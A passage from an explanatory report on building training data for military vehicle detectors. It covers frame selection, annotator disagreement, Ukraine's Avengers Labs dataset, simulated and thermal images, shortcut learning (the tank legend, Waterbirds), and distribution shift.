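The entropy is zero when one class has the whole score, and largest when all classes share it equally. In this invented case, the two measures pick different frames:

| Frame | Tank | Truck | Tractor | Margin | Entropy |
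|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

Frame B has the smallest margin, so under the margin rule annotators would label it next and learn whether the vehicle is a tank or a truck. Under the entropy rule they would start with frame C, where the score is spread over all three classes, and neither rule would select frame A.

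The engineer chooses the rule for selecting frames, but the rule relies on the model's scores, so gaps in the first small training set can carry over into the next one. If that set had no tanks under camouflage nets, the model may confidently score netted tanks as background, and the annotators will never receive those frames because the rule selects only uncertain ones. Adding some randomly chosen frames to each batch gives the annotators a chance to find such cases. A half-hidden truck that gets an uncertain score in one frame will probably get one in the next fifty too, so engineers also have to space out the frames they select.

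The selection also changes the class proportions. Tanks might appear in 1% of the raw frames but in 30% of the selected ones. The correction by Saerens and colleagues won't fully fix this, because the annotators were deliberately given odd-looking tanks, which aren't typical of the field. For the same reason, held-out test images should be a random sample of the footage.

### Labelling, and what to do when annotators disagree

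Cukor called the work of sorting and labelling Maven's data "inherently governmental". In July 2017 a large group of analysts and engineers was cleaning the data. A labelling company was to provide services on the department's classified and unclassified networks so that the department's own workforce could label it.

By December, people had individually labelled more than 150,000 images, and the group hoped to have a million by the end of January, which would have required about 20,000 more a day. Allen explains that the detectors needed this many images to handle varied altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. The developers trained early versions on the images they already had, gave them to drone-video analysts, and used the analysts' comments to adjust their work. Early detections were still wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military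 Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book.

People outside government did some of the labelling. In October 2017 Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw images to CrowdFlower, a company that splits labelling into small tasks for people around the world, according to The Intercept (2019). The images were wide-area motion imagery, which covers a large stretch of ground at once. An account executive at the company, by then renamed Figure Eight, said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. This seems inconsistent with Cukor's remark three months earlier, though he may have meant only the drone video.

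A worker who draws boxes without knowing their purpose can't judge which mistakes matter. The worker has only the written guidelines to go by, so the people who write them decide whether a van half under a bridge gets a box and whether two parked cars that touch get one box or two. The Intercept reports that the project began to show results over the following month, as engineers developed better guidelines for the crowd workers.

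Even with good guidelines, annotators disagree, and the usual way of reporting this can hide how much. Suppose two annotators sort 1,000 vehicles into military and civilian, and each calls 100 of them military. They agree that 50 are military and that 850 are civilian, which makes 90% agreement. But two people who handed out the same number of labels at random would agree on about 82% of the vehicles (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

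(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At least one annotator called 150 vehicles military, but both did so for only a third of them. This low agreement is the main concern if the detector is supposed to find military vehicles.

When annotators disagree, the team has to decide what label to use. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of the vehicles, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't help with mistakes that annotators share. If the guidelines wrongly list a certain flatbed lorry as a missile launcher, all three will label it that way and the vote will be wrong. The team can also send disputed cases to an expert, whose opinion is then treated as correct in training. Or it can keep the split. If two of the three annotators chose "military", a label of two-thirds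 "military" trains the model towards a score of about 0.67 on similar images instead of a confident answer.

Eker and colleagues instead checked all the labels by hand, added missing boxes, removed wrong ones, and masked the parts of images that they could not label reliably. Masking keeps bad labels out of training, but it also removes hard cases. If the test images are masked in the same way, the score doesn't measure how the detector handles those cases, which a camera in the field will still encounter.

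Software can do the first round of labelling. One of the team's datasets had been made for tracking and had a box around only one object in each sequence, so every other vehicle would have counted as background. The team used GroundingDINO, a general-purpose detector, to draw boxes on a sample of frames, then corrected them by hand. This is much faster than drawing every box by hand, but a person checking the boxes may overlook a vehicle that the software missed.

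Developers who work with Ukrainian drone footage disagree about whether the quality of the labels or the number of examples matters more. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" says that the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, puts more weight on quantity and says that his system trained on "millions" of videos. Adding examples helps with random labeling mistakes, which partly cancel out, but not with a mistake in the labeling guidelines, which recurs in every new batch.

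### Releasing the data to developers

Ukraine has gone furthest in turning its footage into training data for others. In March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that partners would be able to train models on millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, without direct access to sensitive information. At the time, more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones were in the air, according to Euromaidan Press, though much of their footage was scattered among units and databases.

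The platform, Avengers Labs, opened to Ukrainian defence companies in August 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes how it works. Most of the data comes from Ukraine's battle-management system, DELTA, whose team also built the platform. Companies sign licensing agreements and must pass checks for ties to Russia, business there, sanctions, and activity in occupied territory. Companies from partner countries can also apply.

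Britain was the first foreign government to get access to the data. It signed an AI agreement with Ukraine on 24 August. Three days later, a defence source confirmed that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and "target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). The first two projects under the agreement aim to turn fibre-optic cables into sensors and to develop low-power chips for unmanned systems.

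In September the British Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). By then the platform held more than five million annotated frames. British companies work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the dataset. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering people who are still fighting.

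These rules protect soldiers, but they also limit developers. Because of the delay, the training images always show a somewhat earlier stage of the war than the one in which the model will be used. If anonymisation removes places and dates, developers can't easily make sure that their held-out test images come from different places than their training images, and testing a model on places it was trained on will overstate how well it works elsewhere.

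The ministry also decides which objects to label. Euromaidan Press lists tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry, Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones, and calls the result a labelled library of what Russian forces look like from a drone. The published lists include no civilians or civilian vehicles. The dataset may well contain some, since combat drones presumably film them. But if they aren't labelled separately, a developer would have to get near-miss negatives (objects that resemble targets but aren't, such as farm machinery) from elsewhere.

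According to the ministry, a system trained on Avengers data analyses over 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets. The 70% figure is the system's recall and doesn't measure how many false alarms it raises. The ministry also says that models trained on the data let drones detect targets by themselves within a defined area and correct their course after an operator has marked a target.

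Private companies also sell labelled war footage. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* reports on Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that offers this footage to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The company has labelled it for aerial object detection, vehicle classification and activity on the ground. In 2025 it won a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years to label data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of Maven.

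A buyer of such a collection avoids the work of labelling but has to accept somebody else's class list and guidelines. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not disclose where the footage came from, which makes it harder to know what it leaves out. He said that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type", which can't be literally true of footage from Ukraine alone, since the country has no jungle.

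The two collections are hard to compare because one is measured in hours and the other in frames. At 30 frames a second, 500,000 hours of video would contain 54 billion frames, and nobody has drawn boxes on all of those by hand. Five million frames would make only 46 hours of continuous video, but if Ukraine took them from tens of thousands of flights, they may show a far greater variety of scenes than 46 hours would suggest. To compare the collections, one would need to know how many separate scenes and objects are labeled in each.

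Russia's defence ministry announced a similar service in October 2026. The details come from Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) and deserve some caution, because Sputnik is a state outlet repeating the ministry's statement. Developers of unmanned systems get processed video from first-person-view drones (which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera), other multirotor drones and fixed-wing drones. More than 40 organisations have reportedly joined. Sputnik does not say how large the collection is or who labels it.

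### Simulated images

A designer who wants a picture of a Leopard tank from behind, in fog, can generate it by computer instead of waiting for a drone to film one. TNO's simulation pipeline uses the graphics program Blender to place 3D models of vehicles in a range of surroundings. The designer sets the viewpoint, the distance, the surface textures, and the vehicle's orientation and equipment. Because the software positions the vehicle, it can output an exact bounding box around it, so no annotator has to draw one.

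A second method uses generative models instead of 3D models. In the study with 15 vehicle types, the team started from FLUX, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. FLUX can draw a convincing armoured vehicle, but it was trained on too few military pictures to get a particular type right. The team fine-tuned a separate version for each type, on either 8 or 24 real photographs, and generated 150 new pictures with each version. GroundingDINO drew the boxes. Each picture got its class label from the version that made it, so a poorly drawn Boxer that looked more like a Patria would still go into training as a Boxer.

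The team then trained detectors on different mixtures and tested each on 449 real photographs. The table gives the average precision in per cent at an overlap of 0.5, as the mean of three runs.

| Training images | With 8 real photos per type | With 24 real photos per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real + generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real + 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
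| Real + generated + 3D simulation | 79.1 | 88.4 |

(In the "generated only" row, the detector itself saw no real photographs, but FLUX had learned from 8 or 24 of them.)

A detector trained on the 3D simulations alone scored 26.6%, lower than one trained on the generated pictures alone. But adding the simulations to eight real photographs per type raised the score by 14.9 points, compared with 8.0 for adding the generated pictures. The team attributes this to the simulations' better coverage of shapes and viewpoints. Another reason seems to be that FLUX had learned each vehicle from the same eight photographs as the detector, so its pictures added less new information.

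FLUX also did not follow many of the designer's instructions. The descriptions specified particular angles and vehicles partly hidden behind rocks, but many of the pictures still showed the vehicle from the front or slightly from the side. For firmer control, the team took outlines of vehicles from the 3D simulations and used an add-on called ControlNet to make FLUX's pictures match them. With eight real photographs per type, replacing the ordinary generated pictures with these guided ones raised the score from 70.9% to 76.0%. When the training set also included the 3D simulations, the same change raised the score from 79.1% to 82.7%.

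That last mixture, which contained 4,500 artificial pictures, did about as well as 24 real photographs of each type (83.1%). Reaching 24 takes only 240 more real photographs, so collecting them is probably easier where that is possible. But an army may have only a few pictures of a new enemy vehicle, and then the artificial ones are very useful.

With 24 real photographs per type, the guided pictures helped less. Without any real photographs, they did slightly worse than ordinary generated ones (55.8% against 57.7%). The team suspects this is because FLUX tends to draw vehicles close up and from the front, which happened to match the test photographs. Those came from the web, where most pictures of tanks are close-ups. If so, the ordinary pictures scored well partly because they lacked variety, and the methods might rank differently on a test with small, distant vehicles.

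The study also used slightly more real data than its labels suggest. The team monitored training with another ten real photographs of each type and kept the version of the detector that did best on them. They did this for the detector trained on simulations too, so an engineer with no real photographs might get less than 26.6%.

### Turning colour pictures into thermal ones

Thermal images are scarcer than colour ones. Making them from colour pictures that already have labels would be convenient, but a colour picture doesn't show what is warm. Two identical trucks look the same in colour even if one has just driven 50 kilometres and the other has stood in the shade all day.

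Eker and colleagues tested how well translation works for places missing from the translating program's infrared training images. They trained several translators on three of their datasets and held back the other two, Kust4K and VTUAV. Kust4K resembles the training data, but VTUAV shows vehicles from only 5 to 20 metres up, much lower than most of the training footage. For each held-back dataset, they translated colour pictures from its training part, added the results to the existing thermal images, trained a vehicle detector, and tested it on real thermal images. The scores are average precision in per cent, this time averaged over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

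| Images added from the new dataset | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour pictures, unchanged | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| The same pictures in greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Translated with Stable Diffusion | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Greyscale and translated together | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Translated with a FLUX editing model | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Real thermal images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Real thermal images from Kust4K raised the score by 16.7 points. Plain greyscale pictures, which contain no heat information, raised it by 8.5 points, about half as much. Much of the benefit evidently came from showing the detector the right scenes, vehicle sizes and camera angles. On VTUAV, greyscale gave only 30% of the gain from real thermal images, and translation made a bigger difference. The team concludes that a realistic thermal appearance matters more when the new place is less like the old ones.

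Detectors trained with added images from the FLUX editing model did worse than detectors trained without any added images. The team inspected the edited images and found that FLUX sometimes moved the vehicles as well as recolouring them. The boxes kept their positions from the colour originals, so some marked road instead of vehicles, and the detectors learned from wrong labels.

The translators learned infrared style mostly from one dataset, which supplied about 95% of the paired images in the three they were trained on. To counter this, the team had Stable Diffusion translate every picture three times, once in the style of each dataset. That raised the VTUAV score from 37.3% to 40.6% but did not improve the Kust4K score. One of the smaller datasets turned out to have a style quite close to VTUAV's, although its scenes looked very different. A designer couldn't have counted on that match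 in advance, but could have known that three styles would cover a wider range of infrared images than one would.

### What narrows the gap between simulated and real performance

Detectors that learn from artificial pictures usually do worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this gap for TNO and FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, and treats it as a form of distribution shift. Artificial images may differ from real ones in lighting, textures, sensor noise, background clutter, and how objects hide one another. Some differences are hard to see. For instance, artificial images tend to vary less in their finest detail. One method the review describes narrows the gap by randomly changing the strength of the coarse and fine patterns in each picture without changing the shapes.

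The review finds that in several studies, making the simulation more varied helped more than making it look more real. In domain randomisation, the designer varies lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses so widely that some pictures may look absurd, and hopes that real images will fall within that range. This fits TNO's earlier work on military vehicles, in which detectors improved further when their simulated training images became more varied.

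Adding a few real images raised performance from 26.6% to 77.8%, although the real images alone reached 62.9%. It is still unclear why so few are enough. They may stop the model from relying on quirks of the graphics software that happen to match the labels. The review also cites evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on artificial ones mainly in their later layers, which combine simple cues such as edges into whole objects. If that is right, a few real images might change how the network combines the cues without it having to relearn them, which would take far more data.

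The choice of detector also matters, and a good score on familiar images is a poor guide for choosing one. In some studies, models trained on massive general datasets did well on unfamiliar images, but their performance dropped sharply when they learned from smaller datasets.

Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that the gap can close completely, because some real-world variation is unpredictable and nobody can simulate it in advance. Simulation lets the designer directly control pose, weather and background, but only for conditions that somebody has thought to include.

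## Features that match the labels by accident

Even if a designer labels every picture correctly, a classifier can learn the wrong thing when an irrelevant feature of the pictures happens to match the labels in the training data. Such a feature, which the designer never meant to teach, is called a shortcut feature. The best-known example is a story about tanks that probably never happened.

### The tank story

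In the usual version of the story, the US Army wanted software that could find camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, trained a neural network on half of each, and kept the rest for testing. The network classified every held-out photograph correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The held-out photographs had the same difference in weather, so testing on them could not reveal the mistake.

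The essayist Gwern Branwen collected dozens of tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they differ in nearly every detail. In some, the tank pictures are the sunny ones. In others, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies, and it may instead detect the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. None of the tellings leads back to a first-hand report. Jeff Kaufman, who also looked for a source, noted in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article. Hubert Dreyfus published a nearly identical passage in a book, also in 1992, without the word "legend".

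Some of the background is real. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a small layered network and used it to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper on the method in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the network worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and that the promised money then went to a group working on optical methods. According to Gwern, there is no mention of a failure in either the paper or Kanal's recollection.

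The weather explanation in the tank story seems to come from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that had learned to detect tanks in a picture of a field. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dark. He did not report that anyone confirmed this. Gwern thinks the speakers were Kanal and Randall, and that as people repeated the remark, they came to describe a possible flaw as an actual one.

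This is plausible, but some details don't match. Fredkin remembered a "random net" and an obvious difference in weather, but Kanal's team calculated its weights statistically, and the photographs in the 1964 paper appear to have similar lighting. Fredkin may have heard a different talk, or the team may have changed its pictures afterwards.

There is also reason to doubt that Kanal and Randall's network could have learned brightness. They first processed their pictures with a Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbours. In its simplest form, it adds up the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the middle value. If the whole picture becomes brighter by 10, both amounts rise by 40 and the result stays the same. A paper in the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) describes a filter with the same property, which compares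 each point with the average of a square frame around it. But neither method removes shadows, because shadows have edges, and in Dreyfus's version the network had learned the shadows.

### Tank recognition in the CIA's files

The CIA was interested in such machines too, and tested the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network. *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects* (Irwin, 2024) traces these tests to wartime research on how people recognise targets. Irwin argues that institutions had decided in advance what counted as a target, so that recognition could lead to action automatically. In this report's terms, they had fixed the labels before anyone built a machine to learn them.

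In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2022) used declassified papers to establish that the National Photographic Interpretation Center had worked on the perceptron from 1963 to 1966. Film from spy planes and satellites was arriving faster than the centre's staff could study it. The perceptron's sensor was a 20-by-20 grid of light detectors, and its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, had only a handful of images to train it on. In 1963 the staff thought the main limitation of such systems was that someone first had to adjust every image to a standard scale and orientation.

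A contractor tested one solution on real tanks. According to the CIA's *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), the system correctly identified 88.9% of tank pictures and 61.4% of background pictures that were not used in training, or 84.3% overall. These figures imply about five tank pictures for each background picture, so a program that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%.

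The contractor also rotated the tank pictures in quarter turns, and accuracy hardly changed, staying between 83% and 90% at all four angles. This was a good test for orientation, which the engineers already knew could cause trouble. They did not test whether the system was responding to the surroundings, and the report lists this as something that still needed checking. It also mentions that some of the target pictures included opaque edges and "auxiliary information". If the background pictures lacked these, the system could have used them to tell targets from backgrounds. Nothing in the report shows that it did, but these features are a more concrete candidate for a shortcut than the weather in the famous story.

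### Why training can pick the wrong feature

Whatever happened in the 1960s, a failure like the one in the story is easy to produce on paper. Suppose a model receives only two numbers for each picture, one for shape and one for brightness. The label y is +1 for a tank and −1 for no tank. Shape always equals y. By accident, all the tank pictures are bright and the others dark, so brightness equals 3y. The model multiplies the two numbers by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results:

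output = w₁ · y + w₂ · 3y = (w₁ + 3w₂) · y

The output equals the label whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) satisfy this equation and use only shape. The weights (0.1, 0.3) also satisfy it, but nine-tenths of their output comes from brightness. Both pairs give zero loss on the training pictures and on any held-out pictures where brightness matches the label by the same accident, so nobody can tell from the scores which pair the model has learned.

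The training procedure determines which exact fit the system learns. Suppose it uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in repeated small steps to reduce the loss, and the loss is the squared difference between output and label. Because y² = 1, the loss is (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)². A small change in w₂ moves the output three times as far as the same change in w₁, so each step changes w₂ by three times as much. If both weights start at zero, w₂ is therefore always three times w₁. Training ends at (0.1, 0.3), the only exact fit with that ratio.

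Suppose the system is then used where the tanks are in dark pictures. A tank there has a shape of 1 and a brightness of −3, so the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model classifies the picture as "no tank". With the weights (1, 0), the output would have been 1. Rescaling the brightness so that it also equals y in training helps only a little, because gradient descent then produces the weights (0.5, 0.5), which give a dark tank an output of 0.

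What does work is adding training examples with the brightness reversed. An exact fit must then also satisfy w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, and the only pair that satisfies both equations is (1, 0). In principle, a single reversed example is enough. In practice, training can take a long time to get there if such examples are rare. With a step size of 0.01, the model classifies bright tanks correctly after one step, but dark tanks may take much longer:

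| Share of training examples with brightness reversed | Steps until the model gets a dark tank right |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 0.1% | About 8,200 |
| 5% | About 160 |
| 50% | 1 |

When one example in 1,000 is reversed, the loss falls from 1 to about 0.003 within 30 steps, but the model still gets every dark tank wrong. An engineer who saw a loss that low would probably stop training.

Training data can rule out a shortcut only if it includes examples in which the feature and the label don't match, and usually someone has to think of including them. Near-miss negatives do this for objects that resemble the target. Brightness is easy to handle once someone has thought of it, because engineers can add darker and brighter copies or subtract each picture's average brightness, but features that nobody noticed are harder to rule out.

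### Shortcuts that did happen

Gwern also gathered real cases. In one, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was training a classifier to recognize 54 classes of insects. The insects were stored in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so they differed from class to class. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that influenced its answers showed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects.

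Dietterich knew the tank story and was embarrassed to have repeated its mistake. He afterwards advised randomising even when you don't know what you are guarding against. This is an important exception to the rule that someone has to think of the shortcut. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, the bubbles would not have matched the classes, even if nobody had noticed them. An army can do something similar with its own vehicles on a test range, but not with enemy vehicles, because it has to film those wherever they happen to be.

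A model in a fish-recognition contest did well at first because the boat in each photograph indicated the species, but it then failed on the contest's validation pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that an older kind of classifier recognised horses by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. A neural network tested on the same collection recognised horses by the animals themselves, but it may have relied on the sky to recognise aeroplanes.

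A shortcut may do no harm until the photographs change. Dermatologists tend to put a ruler next to a skin lesion when it worries them, and one classifier apparently learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. This may work well as long as doctors keep that habit, but it fails if a clinic starts putting a ruler in every photograph. Likewise, a detector that recognises aeroplanes partly by the sky will work well until it has to find one parked on grass.

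Gwern thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. Ordinary testing revealed many of the real mistakes, and modern image classifiers typically start from models pretrained on huge collections of pictures by many photographers, where a model can't rely on any one accidental feature for long. Gwern also cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car classifier scored 57% on the collection it was trained on and 36% on another. That is a large drop, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars. The study did not use neural networks, so it is weak evidence about modern ones.

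### Waterbirds and the worst group

In 2020, two papers gave these problems the names that researchers now use. Robert Geirhos and colleagues described "shortcut learning", in which a model learns a rule that works well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described "underspecification", in which the same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on a held-out test but behave differently in use. The two-number tank detector is underspecified, since every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 passes the test. D'Amour's team also trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out pictures, but their scores varied more on pictures with changes such as altered contrast.

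In the same year, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that lets researchers measure how much a model relies on a known shortcut. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) explains that the dataset combines bird photographs from one public collection with backgrounds from another. The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the standard version, 95% of the training pictures of each type have the matching background, water or land, and the rest have the other background.

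The pictures fall into four groups by bird type and background. Researchers report the worst-group accuracy, which *SAGE* (2026) defines as the lowest test accuracy among the groups. A model that used only the background would score 95% on new pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results for the standard version and for one where every training picture has the matching background. All figures are percentages.

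| Training method | Worst group, 95% matching | Average, 95% matching | Worst group, 100% matching | Average, 100% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9 | 90.7 | 46.4 | 74.8 |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1 | 90.7 | 58.0 | 79.0 |
| LfF | 79.1 | 91.9 | 61.5 | 80.6 |

With ordinary training, the model averaged above 90% accuracy but got more than a third of the pictures wrong in one group. When the feature matched the label in every training picture, accuracy on the worst group fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The results also varied more between runs (by 6.9 points instead of 1.5), as expected when the data leaves more of what the model learns to chance.

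The other two methods change the training procedure, not the pictures. CVaR DRO concentrates on the pictures with the highest loss. LfF ("learning from failure") trains a second network that favours easy features, and gives extra weight to the pictures that network gets wrong. Both methods helped even when every background matched, presumably because some backgrounds are harder to recognise than others, so the shortcut works better on some pictures than on others. Choosing the examples is therefore only one way to discourage a shortcut. But even LfF got more than a third of the worst group wrong in that version.

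### Does balancing the groups solve it?

The obvious remedy is to show each type of bird equally often on water and on land, as in the bottom row of the table of dark tanks. But only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so cutting every group down to 56 would leave 224 pictures, less than 5% of the data. Counting the rare pictures more heavily in the loss keeps all the data, but a large network may memorise the 56 pictures and keep using the background for everything else.

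*Mind the Tail* (2026) shows that the choice of pictures within each group matters as well. It describes a method for selecting a smaller training set that covers a wide range of visual concepts. In the resulting set, 18.8% of the pictures broke the match between bird and background, compared with less than 10% for the other methods tested. The researchers then checked whether this higher share explained the improvement, by filling the same quotas for each group in other ways:

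| How the training pictures were selected | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random, without quotas | 52.3% |
| At random, with the method's group quotas | 63.7% |
| Easy pictures, with the same quotas | 64.0% |
| Difficult pictures, with the same quotas | 52.2% |

Getting the proportions right gained more than 11 points, but filling the same quotas with difficult pictures erased that gain. One possible reason is that a difficult picture often shows a small or half-hidden bird, which leaves the network little to learn from except the background. The paper's method also did better than random selection with the same quotas, so the variety of pictures within a group seems to matter too. For a military dataset, this suggests that a quota such as "20% of tanks in woodland" is not enough by itself, because a designer could meet it with 500 nearly identical frames of one tank under one tree.

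Balancing the training set also requires knowing which features to balance. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the methods it compares by whether they need group labels for the training pictures, only for a smaller validation set, or not at all. The researchers who built Waterbirds know the background of every picture because they added it themselves. Someone with a million frames of drone video would first have to suspect that the background was a problem, then have people or software label it in each frame. Methods that need no group labels avoid this labeling, but researchers still need to know the groups in the test set to measure worst-group accuracy.

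### Do larger models solve it?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested whether shortcuts fade as models grow, as they should if Gwern is right that training on large and varied data gradually removes them. The models learned from pictures and text together. When the researchers varied only the size of the model, larger models did 2.6% better on average on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but their worst-group accuracy fell by 4.2% on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object are planted as shortcuts. The researchers also found that the usual gains from larger models and more data became less reliable as the shortcuts became more complex.

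This counts against the hope that size alone will solve the problem, but not against all of Gwern's argument, which depended mostly on the variety of the training data. Variety has limits too, because some things appear together nearly everywhere. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), such regularities in the training data are an important reason large models report objects that aren't in the picture. A model trained on pictures of harbours that nearly all contain boats may report a boat in an empty harbour.

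Some evidence suggests that examples which break one shortcut can also help with others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions about real pictures with misleading cues. Fine-tuning the models on artificial examples improved their answers even for kinds of cue missing from those examples. This is encouraging for a designer who can't list every shortcut in advance, but the fine-tuning also made the models worse overall.

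The researchers suggest that the models may fundamentally depend on shortcuts, so that discouraging shortcuts also makes the models less accurate. The drop in accuracy could also have a more ordinary cause, since fine-tuning on a narrow set of pictures can lower performance on other kinds, as it did for Liezenga and colleagues' detectors on views from the ground.

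## Conditions, objects and tactics missing from the training data

A classifier that has learned no shortcut features can still fail in the field if its training set contains no images of snow, tanks under nets or drones lying in long grass. The missing radar angles in Shaya's experiments were a fairly mild case of distribution shift. Shifts are larger in war, partly because the enemy stands to gain from them.

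### What can change between training and use

Different kinds of shift need different remedies:

| What changes | Camera example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The appearance of a class | Snow covers a tank, smoke hides half of it, or the army switches from colour cameras to thermal ones | Training examples that show the new appearance |
| The class proportions | A road that normally carries civilian traffic fills with tanks | Correcting the scores for the new proportions |
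| The meaning of a label | Soldiers start moving ammunition in civilian trucks | New labels, and often information that isn't in the picture |

New class proportions are the easiest to handle because, once they are known, the formula by Saerens and colleagues can correct the scores without further training.

The correct label for an object can change while its appearance stays the same. Suppose a designer labels white box trucks "civilian" when one in 1,000 carries ammunition. Then an army requisitions some of them, and the figure rises to one in five. The ammunition trucks look the same as the others from the outside, so a classifier can at best infer from a picture that a truck has a 20% chance of being military. If the designer relabels all the white box trucks "military", the new classifier will be wrong about four out of five. Captured tanks cause a similar problem, because a tank keeps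 its shape when the other side starts using it.

Real shifts often combine these changes. For example, the first heavy snow of winter changes how vehicles look and keeps some civilian drivers at home, which raises the military share of traffic.

### Why a low error rate doesn't carry over

The training loss is computed only from images in the training set, so if a kind of image is missing, the loss is the same whether the model recognizes such images correctly or not.

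A held-out test only helps with images from the same source. Suppose a classifier gets 4% of 2,000 held-out images wrong. If the images are a random sample of what the camera will see, the true error rate is probably within one percentage point of 4%. But suppose that 20% of the images in the field show conditions that neither the training set nor the test contained. The error rate in the field is then

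0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × e

where e is the error rate in the new conditions. Since e could be anything from 0 to 100%, the total could be anything from 3.2% to 23.2%. Testing on another 100,000 images from the old source would pin down the 4% very precisely and leave e as uncertain as before.

Models usually do better than the worst case, because a tank in snow still has a turret and a gun barrel. The formula doesn't give the size of this difference, so someone has to measure it in the new conditions.

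### Military vehicles behind snow, rain and walls

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports one such measurement. CLIP is a family of models pretrained on internet pictures and their accompanying text. Given a list of class names, a CLIP model can classify a picture without any labelled examples by choosing the name that fits it best.

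The team collected about 50 pictures of each of 18 types of military vehicle, and used 16 per type for training and about 30 for testing. It then covered the test pictures with grey, from 0 to 100% of the image in steps of 5%. Some of the grey patterns imitated snow or rain, and others a wall sliding across the view or a row of bars.

The table shows how well one model performed with artificial snow. "Accuracy kept" is the average accuracy across all amounts of snow, divided by accuracy on clear pictures. Multiplying the first two columns gives the third.

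| Version of the model | Accuracy on clear pictures | Accuracy kept in snow | Average accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on military pictures | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Training of the last layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Training of all layers | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

Training the last layer on the team's pictures raised accuracy on clear pictures by 28 points but barely changed average accuracy in snow. With snow covering 30% of the picture, the retrained model scored 43.1%, compared with 49.1% for the model that had never trained on the team's pictures. An engineer who tested only on clear pictures would have chosen the less accurate model for moderate snow.

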